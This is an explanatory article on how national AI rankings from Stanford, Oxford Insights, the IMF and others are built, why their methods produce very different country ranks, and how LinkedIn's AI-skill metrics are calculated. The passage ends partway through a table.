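# What self-reported and platform-derived indicators reveal about national AI capability

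## What are national AI indices made of, and what are they meant to measure?

A national AI index ranks countries by some aspect of artificial intelligence. Its publisher gathers indicators for each country, which are single measured quantities that stand for something broader. For example, the share of job advertisements that are for AI jobs may stand for demand for AI skills. The publisher then rescales the indicators, weights them and adds them up to give each country a score, called a composite index. Stanford University, the consultancy Oxford Insights and many others publish such scores, most of them every year, and governments, development banks and newspapers use them to compare countries.

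The rankings often differ. India came third, behind the United States and China, in the 2025 release of Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, as NDTV reported in *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* (2025). It is 27th of 195 countries in the Government AI Readiness Index that Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) compiled for Oxford Insights. In the International Monetary Fund's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, it was 72nd of 174 when NDTV covered the launch of the Fund's online dashboard in 2024. China is second, eighth and 31st in the same three rankings. Third place goes to Britain in the Oxford Insights index and to the Netherlands in the *World Digital and AI Ranking 2026* (2026) from the Swiss business school IMD. The Russian business outlet ПРАЙМ reported IMD's top three in *IMD назвала США, Сингапур и Нидерланды самыми развитыми странами в сфере ИИ* (2026).

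The editions date from different years, which may explain some of the gap between India's ranks of third and 72nd but is unlikely to explain all 69 places. Interpreting either rank requires knowing what went into the score and what the publisher was trying to measure.

### Three abilities under one name

The term "AI capability" often covers several abilities, and a country can have one without the others. One is building capability, the ability to develop and run advanced AI models with a country's own people, firms and computing power. The United States and China have far more of it than any other country. Iida and colleagues expect a clearer division between "model makers", the few countries with the money and talent to build leading systems, and "model takers", which have to manage the effects of systems that others built.

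A country that doesn't build leading AI models may still benefit greatly from AI if it has high absorptive capacity, a term from the economics of innovation for the ability to recognise, take in and profitably apply knowledge or technology made elsewhere. Denmark is an example. No Danish company makes any of the leading models, but Denmark scored 0.78 out of 1 on the IMF's index at the 2024 launch, just above the United States at 0.77. China, which does build leading models, scored 0.63.

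Safety capacity is a country's ability to test AI systems, detect and respond to harm, and enforce rules on developers and users. Kenya is a partial example of a country with safety capacity that is not a builder. It ranks 68th overall in the Oxford Insights ranking but 18th on Resilience, the part that covers a government's preparation for the social, economic and security risks of AI. It is also the only country in Sub-Saharan Africa that belongs to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of public bodies that study and test AI systems, though membership does not prove that Kenyan officials could examine a frontier model. It is at least as easy to imagine a country with strong developers and no public body able to check their work.

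### The main indices

Stanford's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) defines "AI vibrancy" as the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies within a country. The tool mostly counts research, investment, models and computing equipment, so it mainly measures the building of AI. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer release that extends the data through 2024 and uses fewer indicators. According to the news site AI Spectrum India, the number that counts towards the score fell from 42 to 23.

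The IMF set out to measure something close to absorptive capacity. Its documentation states that the index concerns preparedness to adopt AI and leaves aside leadership in invention, and it advises against using the scores for ranking, advice that the press has mostly ignored. Oxford Insights used to measure how ready a government was to put AI into public services. For the 2025 edition Iida and colleagues replaced this with a wider question: "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" Their reason was that governments also buy AI, promote it in other sectors and protect people from its harms. The answer mixes all three capacities in one number. (Oxford Insights first released that edition in December 2025 with incorrect scores, and replaced it the following month.)

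The Tortoise Global AI Index, from the British news company Tortoise Media, ranks countries on investment, innovation and implementation. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, Puerta Pereira's comparison of nine indices for the Portulans Institute, notes how many of the Tortoise index's indicators are not specific to AI.

Two other indices cover governance, so they come closest to measuring safety capacity. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) scores countries on evidence of policies, public initiatives, civil-society involvement and supporting conditions for AI that respects human rights, and deducts points where a government itself deploys systems of unacceptable risk. The AGILE Index (AI Governance International Evaluation Index), led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is based on the idea that a country's AI governance should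 keep pace with its AI development.

China also has a ranking more like Stanford's. According to a news report by 刘 (2026), *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China gave the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49 in July 2026, with the third country about 20 points further back. The new Global AI Index 2026 from WITSA (2026), an international alliance of technology-industry associations, scores what WITSA calls AI ecosystem development.

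| Index | Publisher | Edition | Countries | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford University | 2025 | 36 (2024 edition) | 23 (42 in the 2024 edition) |
| Government AI Readiness Index | Oxford Insights | 2025, corrected January 2026 | 195 | 69 |
| AI Preparedness Index | IMF | 2023 data, revised December 2024 | 174, nine now without a score | 29 |
| Global AI Index | Tortoise Media | 2024 | 83 | 122 |
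| Global Index on Responsible AI | Global Center on AI Governance | 2026 | 138 (2024 edition) | 38 |
| AGILE Index | Chinese Academy of Sciences and partners | 2025 | 40 | 43 |
| Global AI Innovation Index | Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China | 2026 | 46 | 41 |
| WITSA Global AI Index | WITSA | 2026 | 105 | 83 |

### Where the numbers come from

Most of these publishers take the majority of their figures from other sources, and a figure's source determines what can go wrong with it.

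National agencies and bodies such as the World Bank and the United Nations publish official statistics, including broadband subscriptions, graduates in science and engineering, and tariff rates. These cover many countries but describe the general condition of an economy far more than AI. The IMF's list, for example, includes fixed telephone lines and the reliability of the postal service.

In expert coding, a researcher reads a country's laws and strategies and assigns values according to written rules. A simple example is the AI and Democratic Values Index from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American policy group. According to Puerta Pereira, it gives a country 1 for each "yes", 0.5 for each "partly" and 0 for each "no", up to a total of 12. This method can show that a rule exists more easily than it can show that anyone follows it. Puerta Pereira criticizes the first edition of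 the Global Index on Responsible AI for this, and Adeleke and colleagues revised the second edition partly to strengthen the evidence on implementation.

Perception surveys collect opinions. When a business executive rates the skills of her country's graduates, her answer depends on what she expects and whom she compares them with. Self-reports are factual claims that respondents make about themselves, their firms or their governments. Oxford Insights, for instance, invites governments to submit evidence of their AI work for the 2026 edition of its index.

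Platform-derived indicators come from data that a company collects as a by-product of its service, such as profile counts, job advertisements or usage records. They overlap with self-reports. LinkedIn's count of skills listed on profiles, for example, is a platform record of claims that people make about themselves, so it has the faults of both kinds of data.

Some inputs fit none of these descriptions, because researchers or data firms assemble them from public traces such as scientific papers, patents, company deals and model releases. Others are themselves composite indices. Adeleke and colleagues use several in the part of their index that covers enabling conditions, and the IMF uses United Nations indices of human capital and of readiness for frontier technology. An opinion given in one survey can therefore pass through several scores, until few readers could trace it.

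### Two indices taken apart

Fattorini and colleagues list a source for each of the 42 indicators in the 2024 edition of Stanford's tool. Eleven are platform-derived. Five come from LinkedIn: the growth of AI hiring, the spread of AI skills, the concentration of AI talent, the net migration of people with AI skills, and gender equality among AI workers. One, the share of job advertisements that concern AI, comes from Lightcast, which collects advertisements online. Three come from the analytics firm Quid and measure the number, share and tone of social-media posts about AI. Two come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and count AI projects and the stars users give them. Internet speed, which comes from Ookla, the operator of a popular speed test, could also count as platform-derived.

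These indicators are unevenly spread across the pillars, which are groups of indicators with their own scores. They make up half of the ten indicators in Economy, all three in Public Opinion, and the only one in Diversity. Fattorini and colleagues wanted to include the percentage of businesses that use AI, a very direct measure of absorption, but dropped it because the surveys cover too few countries. They also wanted to include opinion polls, but found that pollsters change their questions and skip years. LinkedIn and Quid can supply a figure for most countries every year. The choice is understandable, but a count of posts is not a good substitute for a poll, even with broad coverage.

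Platform-derived indicators matter a great deal for some countries. India was fifth in the 2024 edition, and the strengths Fattorini and colleagues cite include its second place in GitHub projects, in the volume of social-media posts about AI, and in share of that conversation. A country with a very large, online, English-using population will do well on such counts, particularly because the headline ranking uses totals that are not adjusted for population.

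The IMF's index has no platform data of this sort. Of the 29 inputs in its documentation, the IMF labels 18 as official data or "hard" survey data, one as expert judgement and ten as surveys of perceptions. Six of the ten come from the World Economic Forum, which asks business executives how skilled their own country's graduates are, how flexibly firms set wages, whether pay follows productivity, how easily workers move around, how good the retraining policies are, and how well the law adapts to digital business. None of the six is about AI. For five, the documentation points to World Bank charts for 2017 to 2019, so the executives seem to have answered years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

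Perceptions also make up a larger share of the score than of the list of inputs. The IMF averages the inputs within each of four parts and then averages the parts. The part on regulation and ethics has only two inputs, both perceptions, so that quarter of each country's score is based entirely on perceptions. If every listed input counts equally within its part, perceptions make up about 45 percent of the index, compared with 34 percent of the list.

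India ranks third in Stanford's tool and 72nd in the IMF's partly because they measure different things. Stanford's gives higher scores for large totals of research, code and online discussion, which India has plenty of. The IMF's gives higher scores for broadband lines per head, years of schooling and executives' good opinion of the labour market, and India has much less of these for its size. The rankings can differ this much without either containing an error.

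Neither index contains records of people using AI. Telemetry, the usage data that software automatically sends to its maker, mostly reaches the public in separate rankings, such as the country comparisons that Anthropic and Microsoft publish from data on their own products. Composite indices have been slow to adopt it. None of the 38 indicators in the 2026 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI is a usage record. WITSA's data cutoff was August 2026, late enough for its index to have used such records, but its published summary doesn't list the 83 indicators, so it is unclear whether it did.

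### Two tests of an indicator

There are two broad ways to examine whether any of these numbers is a valid measure. One is to see whether different measures of the same thing agree, which statisticians call convergent validity. If two indices both measure readiness to adopt AI, they should rank countries in roughly the same order. The usual gauge of agreement is a correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that expresses how closely two measures move together. The Spearman version uses only ranks.

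Agreement between indices is easy to overrate because they draw on the same sources. The IMF's index and the 2024 edition of the Oxford Insights index both include government effectiveness, online public services and spending on research and development, so some of their agreement comes from shared inputs. The parts of a single index can also agree for reasons unrelated to AI. WITSA reports that the formation of AI companies is tied with investment as the strongest correlate of an economy's overall score, and concludes that the scarcest capability is "the decisive one". That may be right, but rich countries with deep capital markets tend to do well on most things such an index counts, so its parts would rise and fall together whether or not the total measured anything particular to AI.

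The more demanding test needs a criterion, an independent measure of the thing itself. For building capability, this might be the advanced models that a country's developers have released, and for absorptive capacity, the share of firms that use AI, as measured by a statistical office. A criterion for safety capacity is harder to name. Independence can also be difficult to achieve. Stanford's tool already includes a count of notable models from the research group Epoch AI, so checking the tool against that count would be partly circular. A still harder test is predictive validity, which is how well a measure forecasts the later outcomes it should forecast.

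An indicator may fail against its criterion for many reasons. With platform data, the most commonly suspected one is selection bias, which occurs when the people in the data differ from the population they are supposed to represent. LinkedIn's figures, for example, describe only LinkedIn's members. Selection bias can also affect counts of things such as degree programmes. Britain has the most AI degree programmes in the Education pillar of Stanford's 2024 edition, but the pillar counts only those taught in English, so a programme taught in Korean or Portuguese adds nothing to its country's score.

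Iida and colleagues rank China eighth but write that it probably deserves a higher place. They suspect that missing data distorted the result, since China's government discloses little, data on deployment are hard to obtain from outside, and its technology companies operate largely apart from Western platforms. The pillar scores suggest that the problem may lie in Public Sector Adoption, where China scores 49.02 and Uganda 70.84. China scores between 74 and 93 on the other five pillars.

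## How much does a country's rank depend on how the index is built?

Iida and colleagues suspect that China ranks several places lower in the Oxford Insights index because of missing data. A publisher's choice of method can move a country just as far, even when the data stay the same. This effect is easiest to trace in Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, because Fattorini and colleagues publish its formula, its weights and the share of countries with data for each indicator.

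### From raw figures to a total

The calculation starts by putting each indicator on a scale from 0 to 100, which statisticians call min-max rescaling. The country with the lowest value gets 0, the country with the highest gets 100, and the rest fall in between in proportion to their values:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The tool then takes a weighted average of the indicators in each of its eight pillars, with each indicator weighted from 0 to 10. A second weighted average, across the pillars, gives the country's total. A country that led on every indicator would get 100. In the November 2024 edition, which describes 2023, the United States got 70.06 and China 40.17.

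Private investment, for example, makes up about 3.6 percent of the total score, because it has 10 of the 63 weight points in the Economy pillar, and Economy has 8 of the 35 points shared among the pillars. Investors put $67.22 billion into American AI start-ups in 2023 and $7.76 billion into Chinese ones. If the lowest country's figure was close to zero, the United States scores 100 on this indicator and China about 11.5, which adds 3.6 points to the American total and 0.4 to the Chinese one.

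Because the scale depends on the leading country, a country's score can fall while the thing being measured grows. If a country's private investment doubled in a year when American investment tripled, its score on that indicator would drop by a third. A fall in a country's total score is therefore weak evidence that its AI sector has shrunk.

### One outlier and a crowded middle

The American figure is so large that nearly every other country falls in the bottom tenth or so of the scale. The table compares Stanford's method with a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling adds the same amount to the score. The last two countries are invented, and both columns assume the lowest country attracted $10 million.

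| Private AI investment in 2023 | Stanford's scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| United States, $67.22 billion | 100 | 100 |
| China, $7.76 billion | 11.5 | 75.5 |
| Invented country, $2 billion | 3.0 | 60 |
| Invented country, $500 million | 0.7 | 44 |

Both scales are reasonable. Training a leading model takes a very large sum whatever the size of the country, so Stanford's scale works fairly well for measuring the capability to build such models. For absorptive capacity, the fourfold gap between the two invented countries could matter a great deal, but Stanford's method reduces it to less than a tenth of a point in the total score.

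One LinkedIn indicator, AI talent concentration, is the share of a country's LinkedIn members who list AI skills or work in AI jobs. Shares like this usually differ between countries by much less than investment does, but min-max rescaling stretches the gap between the lowest and highest countries over the full 100 points. If the share ran from 0.4 percent in the lowest country to 1.4 percent in the highest, an extra tenth of a percentage point would add 10 points on this indicator, as much as an extra $6.7 billion would add on the private investment indicator.

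How the index is built matters most when countries have similar scores. For 2023, the United Arab Emirates ranked fifth with 22.72 points and France sixth with 22.54. France could have closed that gap with about eight more points on talent concentration, or with roughly $3.3 billion more in private investment.

Luxembourg scores almost as high as China on economic competitiveness, one of three sub-indices that Fattorini and colleagues also publish. The United States scores 59.27, China 27.09 and Luxembourg 26.25. They attribute Luxembourg's place to its high standing on LinkedIn's measures of AI hiring, AI talent concentration and net migration of AI skills. These three measures carry 18 of the sub-index's 63 weight points. A country with the maximum score on all three and zero on everything else, including every measure of investment, would score 28.6 and rank above China.

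Other indicators besides LinkedIn's ratios have such an effect. Having a national AI strategy, a yes-or-no indicator, is worth 4.4 points of the total, more than the United States gains from leading the world in private investment. Internet speed seems to count for even more. Data on semiconductor exports were missing for every country in 2023, and the tool spreads a missing indicator's weight over the others. If it does so within the Infrastructure pillar, median download speed makes up about 5 percent of the total, compared with 3.7 percent for a country's number of notable AI models.

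In a rough comparison of the other two sub-indices, laws, strategies and social-media posts separate the countries behind the leaders about as much as research, models and computing power do. On innovation, which makes up about 46 percent of the total, Japan came fourth with 16.96 points and Spain tenth with 11.18. On policy, governance and public engagement, which makes up about 17 percent, Belgium came third with 55.92 and Saudi Arabia, also in the top ten, scored 39.73. After weighting, the innovation gap is worth 2.6 points in the total and the policy gap is worth 2.8.

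Only about nine points separated third place from tenth for 2023. Fattorini and colleagues advise readers to interpret ranks below the top few flexibly, because small changes in the weights can alter them. They also warn that an unusual value in one year can change a country's rank, and they plan to add three- or five-year averages. The United Arab Emirates ranked fifth partly because of such values. It was among the top three countries for minority-stake and public-offering investment in 2023, and a few large deals can determine both figures.

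### Filling the gaps

LinkedIn's talent ratios cover only 25 of the 36 countries. For the other 11, the tool fills in the median of the countries that have data for that year. Fattorini and colleagues chose this method because it keeps the data complete and avoids the biases that more complex methods might introduce.

Filling in missing data with the median affects some indicators more than others. The median country attracts so little investment compared with the United States that an imputed value adds almost nothing to a country's total. When the indicator is a ratio, the median probably lies much further up the scale, so a country without data gets a middling score. That helps a country whose true value is low and hurts one whose true value is high.

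The indicators on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build other products, are harder to interpret. Only 15 of the 36 countries have data for 2023. If some of the other 21 produced no such models, the rule would give them the median of the countries that did. Others may have produced models that the sources missed, since Fattorini and colleagues say that the sources are mostly in English and underrepresent some countries.

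The tool normally requires a country to have data for 70 percent of the indicators, averaged over three years. Fattorini and colleagues made exceptions for Estonia, Malaysia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey because of their strategic importance, and ask users to treat these countries' results with caution. In 2023, Russia had data for 55 percent of the indicators, compared with 83 percent for China and 98 percent for the United States.

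### Four people's weights

Four senior members of Stanford's AI Index team each assigned weights to the pillars and indicators, and the tool uses the median of their choices as its default weights. Anyone can change the weights with sliders, but the rankings newspapers print use the defaults.

In September 2024, Fattorini and colleagues published a ranking for 2023. In November they published another for the same year, with different default weights. Both papers list the same 42 indicators, formula and data coverage. The weights are the main difference, so comparing the two rankings comes close to an experiment on the effect of weighting.

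| Pillar | Share of total, September 2024 (%) | Share of total, November 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 18.2 | 28.6 |
| Economy | 18.2 | 22.9 |
| Infrastructure | 14.5 | 17.1 |
| Policy and governance | 12.7 | 11.4 |
| Responsible AI | 10.9 | 5.7 |
| Public opinion | 10.9 | 5.7 |
| Education | 9.1 | 5.7 |
| Diversity | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Some of the September weights were odd. The gender balance of AI workers on LinkedIn, the only indicator in the Diversity pillar, made up 5.5 percent of the total, while private investment made up 2.2 percent and notable AI models 1.7 percent. In November the gender indicator's weight fell to 2.9 percent, and the other two rose to 3.6 and 3.7 percent.

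Much of the reweighting was a response to weak data. The team thought Education and Responsible AI relatively important but gave them low weights because their data covered some countries better than others. It set the weight of AI job advertisements to zero because only 39 percent of the countries had figures. The eleven platform-derived indicators' share of the total fell from about 28 percent to about 22 percent. The reweighting was probably an improvement, but a weight now reflects both how much the team thinks something matters and how well it can be measured, so a reader cannot tell from Education's weight of 2 alone how important the team considered it.

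The ranking stayed fairly stable. The United States, China and Britain kept the first three places, and France, South Korea and Germany stayed sixth, seventh and eighth. But India and the Emirates swapped fourth and fifth, and Japan replaced Belgium in the top ten. Indicators on which India did well, such as conference paper citations and GitHub projects, more than doubled their share of the total. Foundation models and gender balance, on which the Emirates did well, lost weight, and the country's score fell from 28.96 to 22.72.

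### India's four ranks

The 2025 release used newer data and fewer indicators. Fattorini and colleagues also recalculated the 2023 results for that release, which makes 2023 and 2024 comparable. Outlook Business reported the results for India and Britain in *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* (2025).

| Edition | Year described | India's rank | India's score | Britain's rank | Britain's score |
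|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 2023 | 5 | 28.16 | 3 | 31.89 |
| November 2024 | 2023 | 4 | 25.54 | 3 | 27.21 |
| 2025 | 2023 | 7 | not reported | 6 | not reported |
| 2025 | 2024 | 3 | 21.59 | 5 | 16.64 |

India's rank for 2023 was fourth, fifth or seventh, depending on the edition. Going by the headline rankings of November 2024 and November 2025, India appears to have risen one place and Britain to have fallen two. Under the 2025 method, India rose four places and Britain rose one, so comparing the headline rankings gives the wrong direction of change for Britain.

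India's score was lower when it ranked third than when it ranked fifth a year earlier, because the index's indicators had changed and the scale had changed with them. For 2024 the United States scored 78.60 and China 36.95. India was about 15 points behind China but only about four ahead of South Korea, which scored 17.24, and South Korea and Britain were 0.6 points apart. India's rise under a constant method is evidence that its measured AI activity grew relative to that of other countries. It's weaker evidence that India has become the world's third AI power, as a reader might conclude from the headline.

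All these ranks use totals. Stanford also offers a version adjusted for population, in which Luxembourg came first for 2023 with 46.84 points, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. The same three countries led in the same order in the September edition, so the new weights mattered little here. Adjusting for population mattered far more, since Luxembourg is not in the top ten on totals.

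Whether totals or figures per head are better depends on the capacity being measured. A frontier model costs as much to train in a small country as in a large one, so totals are the natural measure of the capability to build AI. Figures per head seem better for absorptive capacity, which concerns how far AI reaches into ordinary firms and offices. But dividing by population makes little sense for some indicators. Luxembourg's lead comes partly from the Policy and Governance pillar. If the tool divides the number of AI laws by population, one law in a country of under a million people counts for hundreds of times as much as one in the United States.

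### A new question at Oxford Insights

Oxford Insights made a larger change in 2025. Its 2024 index had 40 indicators in three pillars: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The 2025 edition by Iida and colleagues has 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. The new framework matches the index's wider question about harnessing AI for the public's benefit.

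China rose from 23rd to eighth in that edition. Iida and colleagues say the rise reflects growing evidence of what the country can do. They point out that Chinese researchers published as many AI papers in 2024 as researchers in the United States, Britain and the European Union combined, and that the state has put more than $140 billion into its chip industry. These are good reasons to rank China high, but research papers and chips also fit more naturally into the new pillars on infrastructure and development than into the old index, which was about running public services. Oxford Insights would need to score 2024 with the 2025 method, as Stanford did for 2023, to show how much of the 15-place rise came from China's progress and how much from the new framework.

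There may be another break in the series in 2026, when Iida and colleagues plan to refine their approach again. Revising an index makes sense in a field that changes this quickly, but a government that sets a target rank for 2030 may be measured by several different methods before then.

### Seven indices side by side

Editions of one index differ because its publisher changes the method. Indices from different publishers also differ in what they aim to measure. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compares seven indices. It starts with those from Tortoise, Stanford, Oxford Insights and the IMF, along with the OECD's Going Digital Toolkit, which covers digital technology in general. It then adds the AGILE Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI.

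He calculated the correlation between countries' scores for every pair of indices. The average was 0.47 for the five and 0.33 for all seven, which implies an average of only about 0.2 for pairs that include at least one of the two added indices. Some pairs agree closely, such as Oxford Insights and the IMF (0.93) and Tortoise and Stanford (0.88). Others hardly agree, such as the IMF and Stanford (0.32) and Tortoise and the OECD (0.05). The correlation between Stanford and the Global Index on Responsible AI is −0.44, meaning that countries with high scores on one tend to have low scores on the other.

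He also compared countries' ranks and measured the spread between each country's best and worst. His IMF ranks differ slightly from those NDTV reported in 2024.

| Index (number of countries) | Estonia | China | India | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise (83) | 32 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Stanford (36) | 32 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Oxford Insights (183) | 21 | 23 | 45 | 1 | 5 |
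| OECD Going Digital (44) | 2 | 11 | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| IMF (174) | 5 | 29 | 65 | 3 | 12 |
| AGILE (40) | not ranked | 1 | 34 | 2 | 5 |
| Responsible AI (138) | 6 | 32 | 25 | 5 | 4 |
| Spread | 30 | 31 | 61 | 4 | 12 |

The spreads can mislead because the lists differ in length. Estonia ranks 32nd in both Tortoise and Stanford, which puts it in the top 40 percent of Tortoise's 83 countries but near the bottom of Stanford's 36. India's lowest rank, 65th in the IMF's index, is still in the top 40 percent, while its 34th place in AGILE is a much poorer result because AGILE ranks only 40 countries. Estonia's Stanford rank also depends on imputation, because Estonia is one of six countries that fall short of the tool's data threshold.

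The correlations are also limited because each uses only the countries that both indices cover, and those groups differ greatly. Oxford Insights and the IMF share well over a hundred countries, from the poorest to the richest, and almost any two measures of good government and infrastructure will agree across that range. Stanford's countries are mostly rich or large. Small differences in method can reorder countries that resemble each other, which lowers the correlation even if the indices are no worse. The gap between 0.93 and 0.32 is partly due to the different samples, and Levy Yeyati himself warns against comparing coefficients from samples of different sizes.

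The correlations between indices use scores instead of ranks, so one extreme country can affect them strongly. The United States has 100 points in Tortoise's index, China has 54, and Britain, in fourth place, has 30. A country that far ahead in two indices raises the correlation between them, which may account for some of the 0.88 between Tortoise and Stanford. A Spearman correlation, which uses ranks, would reduce the problem. The −0.44 between Stanford and the Global Index on Responsible AI is therefore surprising, because the United States and Britain are near the top of both.

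The data come from index editions dated 2023 to 2025 and contain some errors. Levy Yeyati's table ranks the United States 17th in Stanford's tool, which must be a misprint because he gives a spread of only four between the country's ranks. He writes that Stanford covers no Latin American countries, though it covers Brazil and Mexico. The notes to one chart give a count of 306 countries outside Latin America and the Caribbean for an index that he says has 183 in all, so some countries probably appear more than once in the chart's data. Such errors are very unlikely to change the general finding that the indices often disagree, but they might change the second decimal place of any one correlation.

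### What agreement and disagreement can mean

Two indices can agree a good deal just because they share inputs. If each averages ten unrelated, equally variable inputs and four of these are common to both, their correlation will be about 0.4. The digital infrastructure components of the IMF and Oxford Insights indices have a correlation of 0.92, presumably because both rely on much the same data about internet access. Indices can also agree because they all give high scores to rich countries, or to large ones. Tortoise and Stanford both publish rankings based on totals, which favour large countries.

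Disagreement between the indices may be harmless. Many of their defenders would say that they measure different things and should produce different results. Puerta Pereira sorts them into two families, one covering the development and adoption of AI and a country's economic or technical preparedness for it, and the other covering governance, ethics and democratic values. A country can invest heavily in AI and regulate it badly, so a low correlation between the families would not discredit either.

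This defence explains a good deal, but it implies that measures of the same thing should agree, and often they don't. Levy Yeyati compared the parts of six indices that deal with innovation or research and development. Their average correlation was 0.58, which is higher than for the indices as a whole but not strong. For these parts, the correlation was 0.86 between Tortoise and Stanford but only 0.02 between Stanford and the IMF. Governance rankings also disagree. China is first in AGILE and 32nd in the Global Index on Responsible AI.

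Rankings differ partly because similarly labelled parts of the indices measure different things. Stanford's research pillar gives more weight to large totals, while the IMF's part on innovation and economic integration reflects the general condition of an economy, as do the indices they belong to. Neither quite measures how innovative a country is in AI. The defence that the indices measure different things is sound for a reader who knows what each one measures, but it does little to help a finance minister who sees only the league table.

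Levy Yeyati lists further causes of disagreement. Indices leave out what is hard to count, such as innovation in the informal economy or work documented only in Spanish or Portuguese. They apply one framework to countries as different as Norway and Nigeria. They also lag behind the technology. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that the data infrastructure needed to track AI's impact is struggling to keep pace with AI.

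### A scorecard without a league table

His proposed remedy has two parts. One is another composite index. He would sort the smallest published components of existing indices into six pillars and average them with equal weights. Where two components measure much the same thing, he would keep one and use the other as a check. This would reduce double counting, but any faults in the data would remain, and equal weights are as much a choice as Stanford's weights.

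The more original part of Levy Yeyati's proposal is an adaptive index. Every country would report on the same foundations, such as electricity, connectivity, digital skills and the quality of institutions. Each would then choose modules to suit its own aims, whether innovation, economic growth, social resilience or development. Governments, firms and civil society would set the weights together, and the results would show each country's progress towards its own goals, without ranking countries. Use would be voluntary and separate from development finance, which Levy Yeyati hopes would remove the temptation to invest just to raise a score. He suggests a 12-month pilot in Latin America and the Caribbean. *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), the version that the Inter-American Development Bank published in March 2026, presents the proposal as an Adaptive AI Readiness Scorecard.

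Such a scorecard could help a ministry decide what to do next, which a rank of 27th or 72nd cannot. But if each country picks its own modules and weights, the results can't be used to compare countries, and a government could pick the modules in which it already does well. The scorecard also needs data that few countries have. Levy Yeyati's suggested indicators include the share of firms in each sector that use AI, the kind of figure that Stanford had to leave out.

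## What do LinkedIn profiles show about a country's AI skills?

LinkedIn is a professional networking site with more than 1.3 billion members. Their profiles list jobs, employers, a location and usually some skills. The company combines these entries into national figures, which Stanford HAI publishes in its annual AI Index Report and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes on its AI website. LinkedIn data also helped Luxembourg almost match China on economic competitiveness in Stanford's tool.

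### From a profile to a national figure

LinkedIn members choose which skills to list, and LinkedIn matches those skills to a standard list. That list had more than 41,000 entries, according to the methodological note in the OECD's *LinkedIn data*. LinkedIn's specialists sort the entries into 249 groups, and since 2023 they have split AI skills into two categories. "AI engineering" includes machine learning, computer vision and TensorFlow, a programming toolkit. "AI literacy" includes prompt engineering, ChatGPT and image generators such as Midjourney.

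The LinkedIn figure that newspapers quote most is a country's relative AI skill penetration. LinkedIn calculates it from lists of skills, so despite its name it is not the share of people who have AI skills. For each occupation in a country, LinkedIn finds the 50 most characteristic skills and calculates what share are AI skills. If four of the 50 for engineers concern AI, penetration among engineers is 8 percent.

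The most characteristic skills are not the most common ones. People in nearly every occupation list Microsoft Word, so it says little about any of them. LinkedIn therefore ranks skills with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a formula from text analysis. It gives a skill a high score if many people in the occupation list it and few other occupations have it. In its simplest form:

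score = share of people in the occupation who list the skill × log (number of occupations ÷ number of occupations in which the skill appears)

The table applies this formula, with logarithms to base 10, to an invented country with 100 occupations and 1,000 engineers.

| Skill | Engineers who list it | Occupations in which it appears | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 400 | 25 | 0.24 |
| Machine learning | 150 | 5 | 0.20 |
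| Project management | 500 | 80 | 0.05 |
| Microsoft Word | 600 | 100 | 0 |

Machine learning ranks well above project management, although fewer than a third as many engineers list it. If machine learning spread to 50 occupations while the same 150 engineers listed it, its score would fall below 0.05 and it might drop off the engineers' list. The method is good at finding specialities but less suited to a general-purpose tool that every occupation takes up, which is roughly what advocates of AI adoption hope AI will become.

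To compare countries, LinkedIn adds up a country's penetration across occupations and divides the total by the sum of the global averages for the same occupations. Suppose AI skills make up 8 percent of the list for engineers in one country, 6 percent for analysts and none for teachers, and the global averages are 4, 3 and zero. The country's relative penetration is 14 ÷ 7, or 2.0. Because the measure compares the same occupations, having many engineers does not by itself raise a country's score.

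The 2026 edition of Stanford HAI's report ranks India first with a ratio of 2.95, followed by the United States at 2.02 and Germany at 1.83. India's ratio means that, within the same occupations, AI skills make up about three times as large a share of the characteristic-skill lists as in the average country. For example, if the average country has one AI skill on an occupation's list of 50, a country with three would already have a ratio of 3.0 for that occupation. The ratio does not measure how many people have AI skills, how good they are at AI, or how large the workforce is.

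The figure also changes slowly, because LinkedIn pools the skills that members have added since 2015. And it doesn't show the large differences within countries. Measured against the same global average, Indian men score 3.05 and Indian women 1.94. In the United States, men score 2.13 and women 1.38.

### Talent, hiring and migration

Three other measures count the people LinkedIn classes as "AI talent". According to Stanford HAI, members qualify if they have listed at least two AI engineering skills or have ever worked in an AI job. An AI job is an occupation in which AI skills are prevalent. LinkedIn identifies these occupations with its own penetration measure, so the job criterion also depends partly on listed skills.

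AI talent concentration, as before, is their share of a country's LinkedIn members, and their share of its workers may be quite different.

LinkedIn's hiring rate is the percentage of members who started with a new employer in a given period. The AI hiring ratio compares the year-over-year change in that rate for AI talent with the change for all members. If the overall rate falls by 20 percent and the AI rate falls by 10 percent, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, and the AI Index would show growth of 12.5 percent even though AI hiring fell.

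Net AI talent migration is arrivals minus departures per 10,000 LinkedIn members. LinkedIn counts a move when a member changes the location on their profile, so it misses anyone who moves without updating it. Small countries can reach high rates with few people. Luxembourg's rate of 5.23 would mean a net gain of about 210 people in a country with 400,000 members, while the American rate of 1.22 would mean 24,400 in a country with 200 million.

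The table gives the 2025 values that Stanford HAI reports, together with relative penetration. The main charts show only the top 15 countries for three of the measures.

| Country | Relative AI skill penetration | AI talent concentration | AI hiring growth relative to all hiring | Net AI talent migration per 10,000 members |
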